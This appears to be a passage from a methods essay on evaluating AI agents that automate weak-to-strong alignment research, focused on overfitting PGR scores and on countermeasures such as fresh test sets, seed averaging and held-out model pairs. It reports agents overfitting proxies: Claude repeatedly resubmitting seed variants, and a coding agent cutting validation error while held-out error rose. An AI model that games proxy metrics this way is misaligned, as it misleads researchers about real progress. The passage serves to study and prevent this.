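Telling an agent not to overfit may not be enough. In a comment on the online post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, one experimenter describes telling Claude that its true goal was to do well on a hidden test set and that the validation scores were only proxies. Claude's last 13 submissions were still variations of one algorithm with different seeds, though the experimenter had also required 20 submissions, which may have encouraged this. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions worked only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours, which would leave the agents with very little feedback.

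The most direct protection is to score the winner once, on fresh questions that played no part in the search. This removes the advantage of lucky questions, but not that of a lucky training run. If one seed produced a better model, that model will also do well on the fresh questions, while the same method with another seed may not. Measuring the method rather than the model therefore requires new seeds as well as new questions.

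The drawback is that those correctly labelled questions can't be used in the search, and there have to be enough of them. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the measured improvement, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. With a 20-point gap, an error of that size changes PGR by 0.3. With 1,000 questions and the same gap, the standard error of PGR is about 0.08.

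The fresh set also loses its value if the experimenter scores several finalists on it and reports the best. Chen and colleagues avoided this by using three sets of evaluations. The agents improved their methods on the first set, and the researchers chose among the leading methods with the second. The final test was an automated audit of the models' behaviour, which had not been used in either step.

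Averaging several seeds for each method, instead of keeping the best one, reduces the noise before selection. If all the noise comes from seeds, averaging five of them lowers the inflation in the best-of-20 example from 0.19 to 0.08, but requires five times as much training. Less training is needed to run each method once and then retrain only the few best with new seeds. Their averages should leave out the first run, because it was used to select them and its score is probably high partly by luck.

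Averaging the scores of several models is different from combining their predictions into one answer. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined the predictions of 16 models trained with different random seeds. This is legitimate, but combining models often improves accuracy by itself, so a fair ceiling would also come from combining 16 models trained on correct labels.

Searching over several model pairs, with supervisors from near chance to near the ceiling, makes it harder for a method to win because of a peculiarity of one pair. It also multiplies the training compute by the number of pairs, and the agents can still overfit to the whole group. *cua-speedrun* (2026) describes a coding agent that searched for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from only 32 of them. Over 34 attempts on data from six models, the agent reduced the validation error from 2.43 points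 to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which it never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00. At least one pair should therefore stay out of the search until the end.

The average PGR over several pairs is a poor target for such a search, and the pooled ratio is safer, because the agents would raise the average most by getting lucky on the pair with the narrowest gap.

Setting a minimum gap before the search limits how much the ratio can magnify noise. If S has 1 point of noise, the gap must be about 19 points for a search of 20 runs, or about 27 for 150, to keep the expected inflation in PGR below 0.1. The experimenter should also measure W and C beforehand, with several seeds, and keep them fixed. Otherwise the search could raise PGR by finding a pair with a badly trained ceiling.

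A minimum gap that high excludes near-peer supervisors, so the search provides no evidence about them. A separate search for those supervisors can rank students by accuracy. Within one model pair with a positive gap, accuracy ranks students in the same order as PGR, and the effect of luck is easier to see because the scores stay in percentage points.
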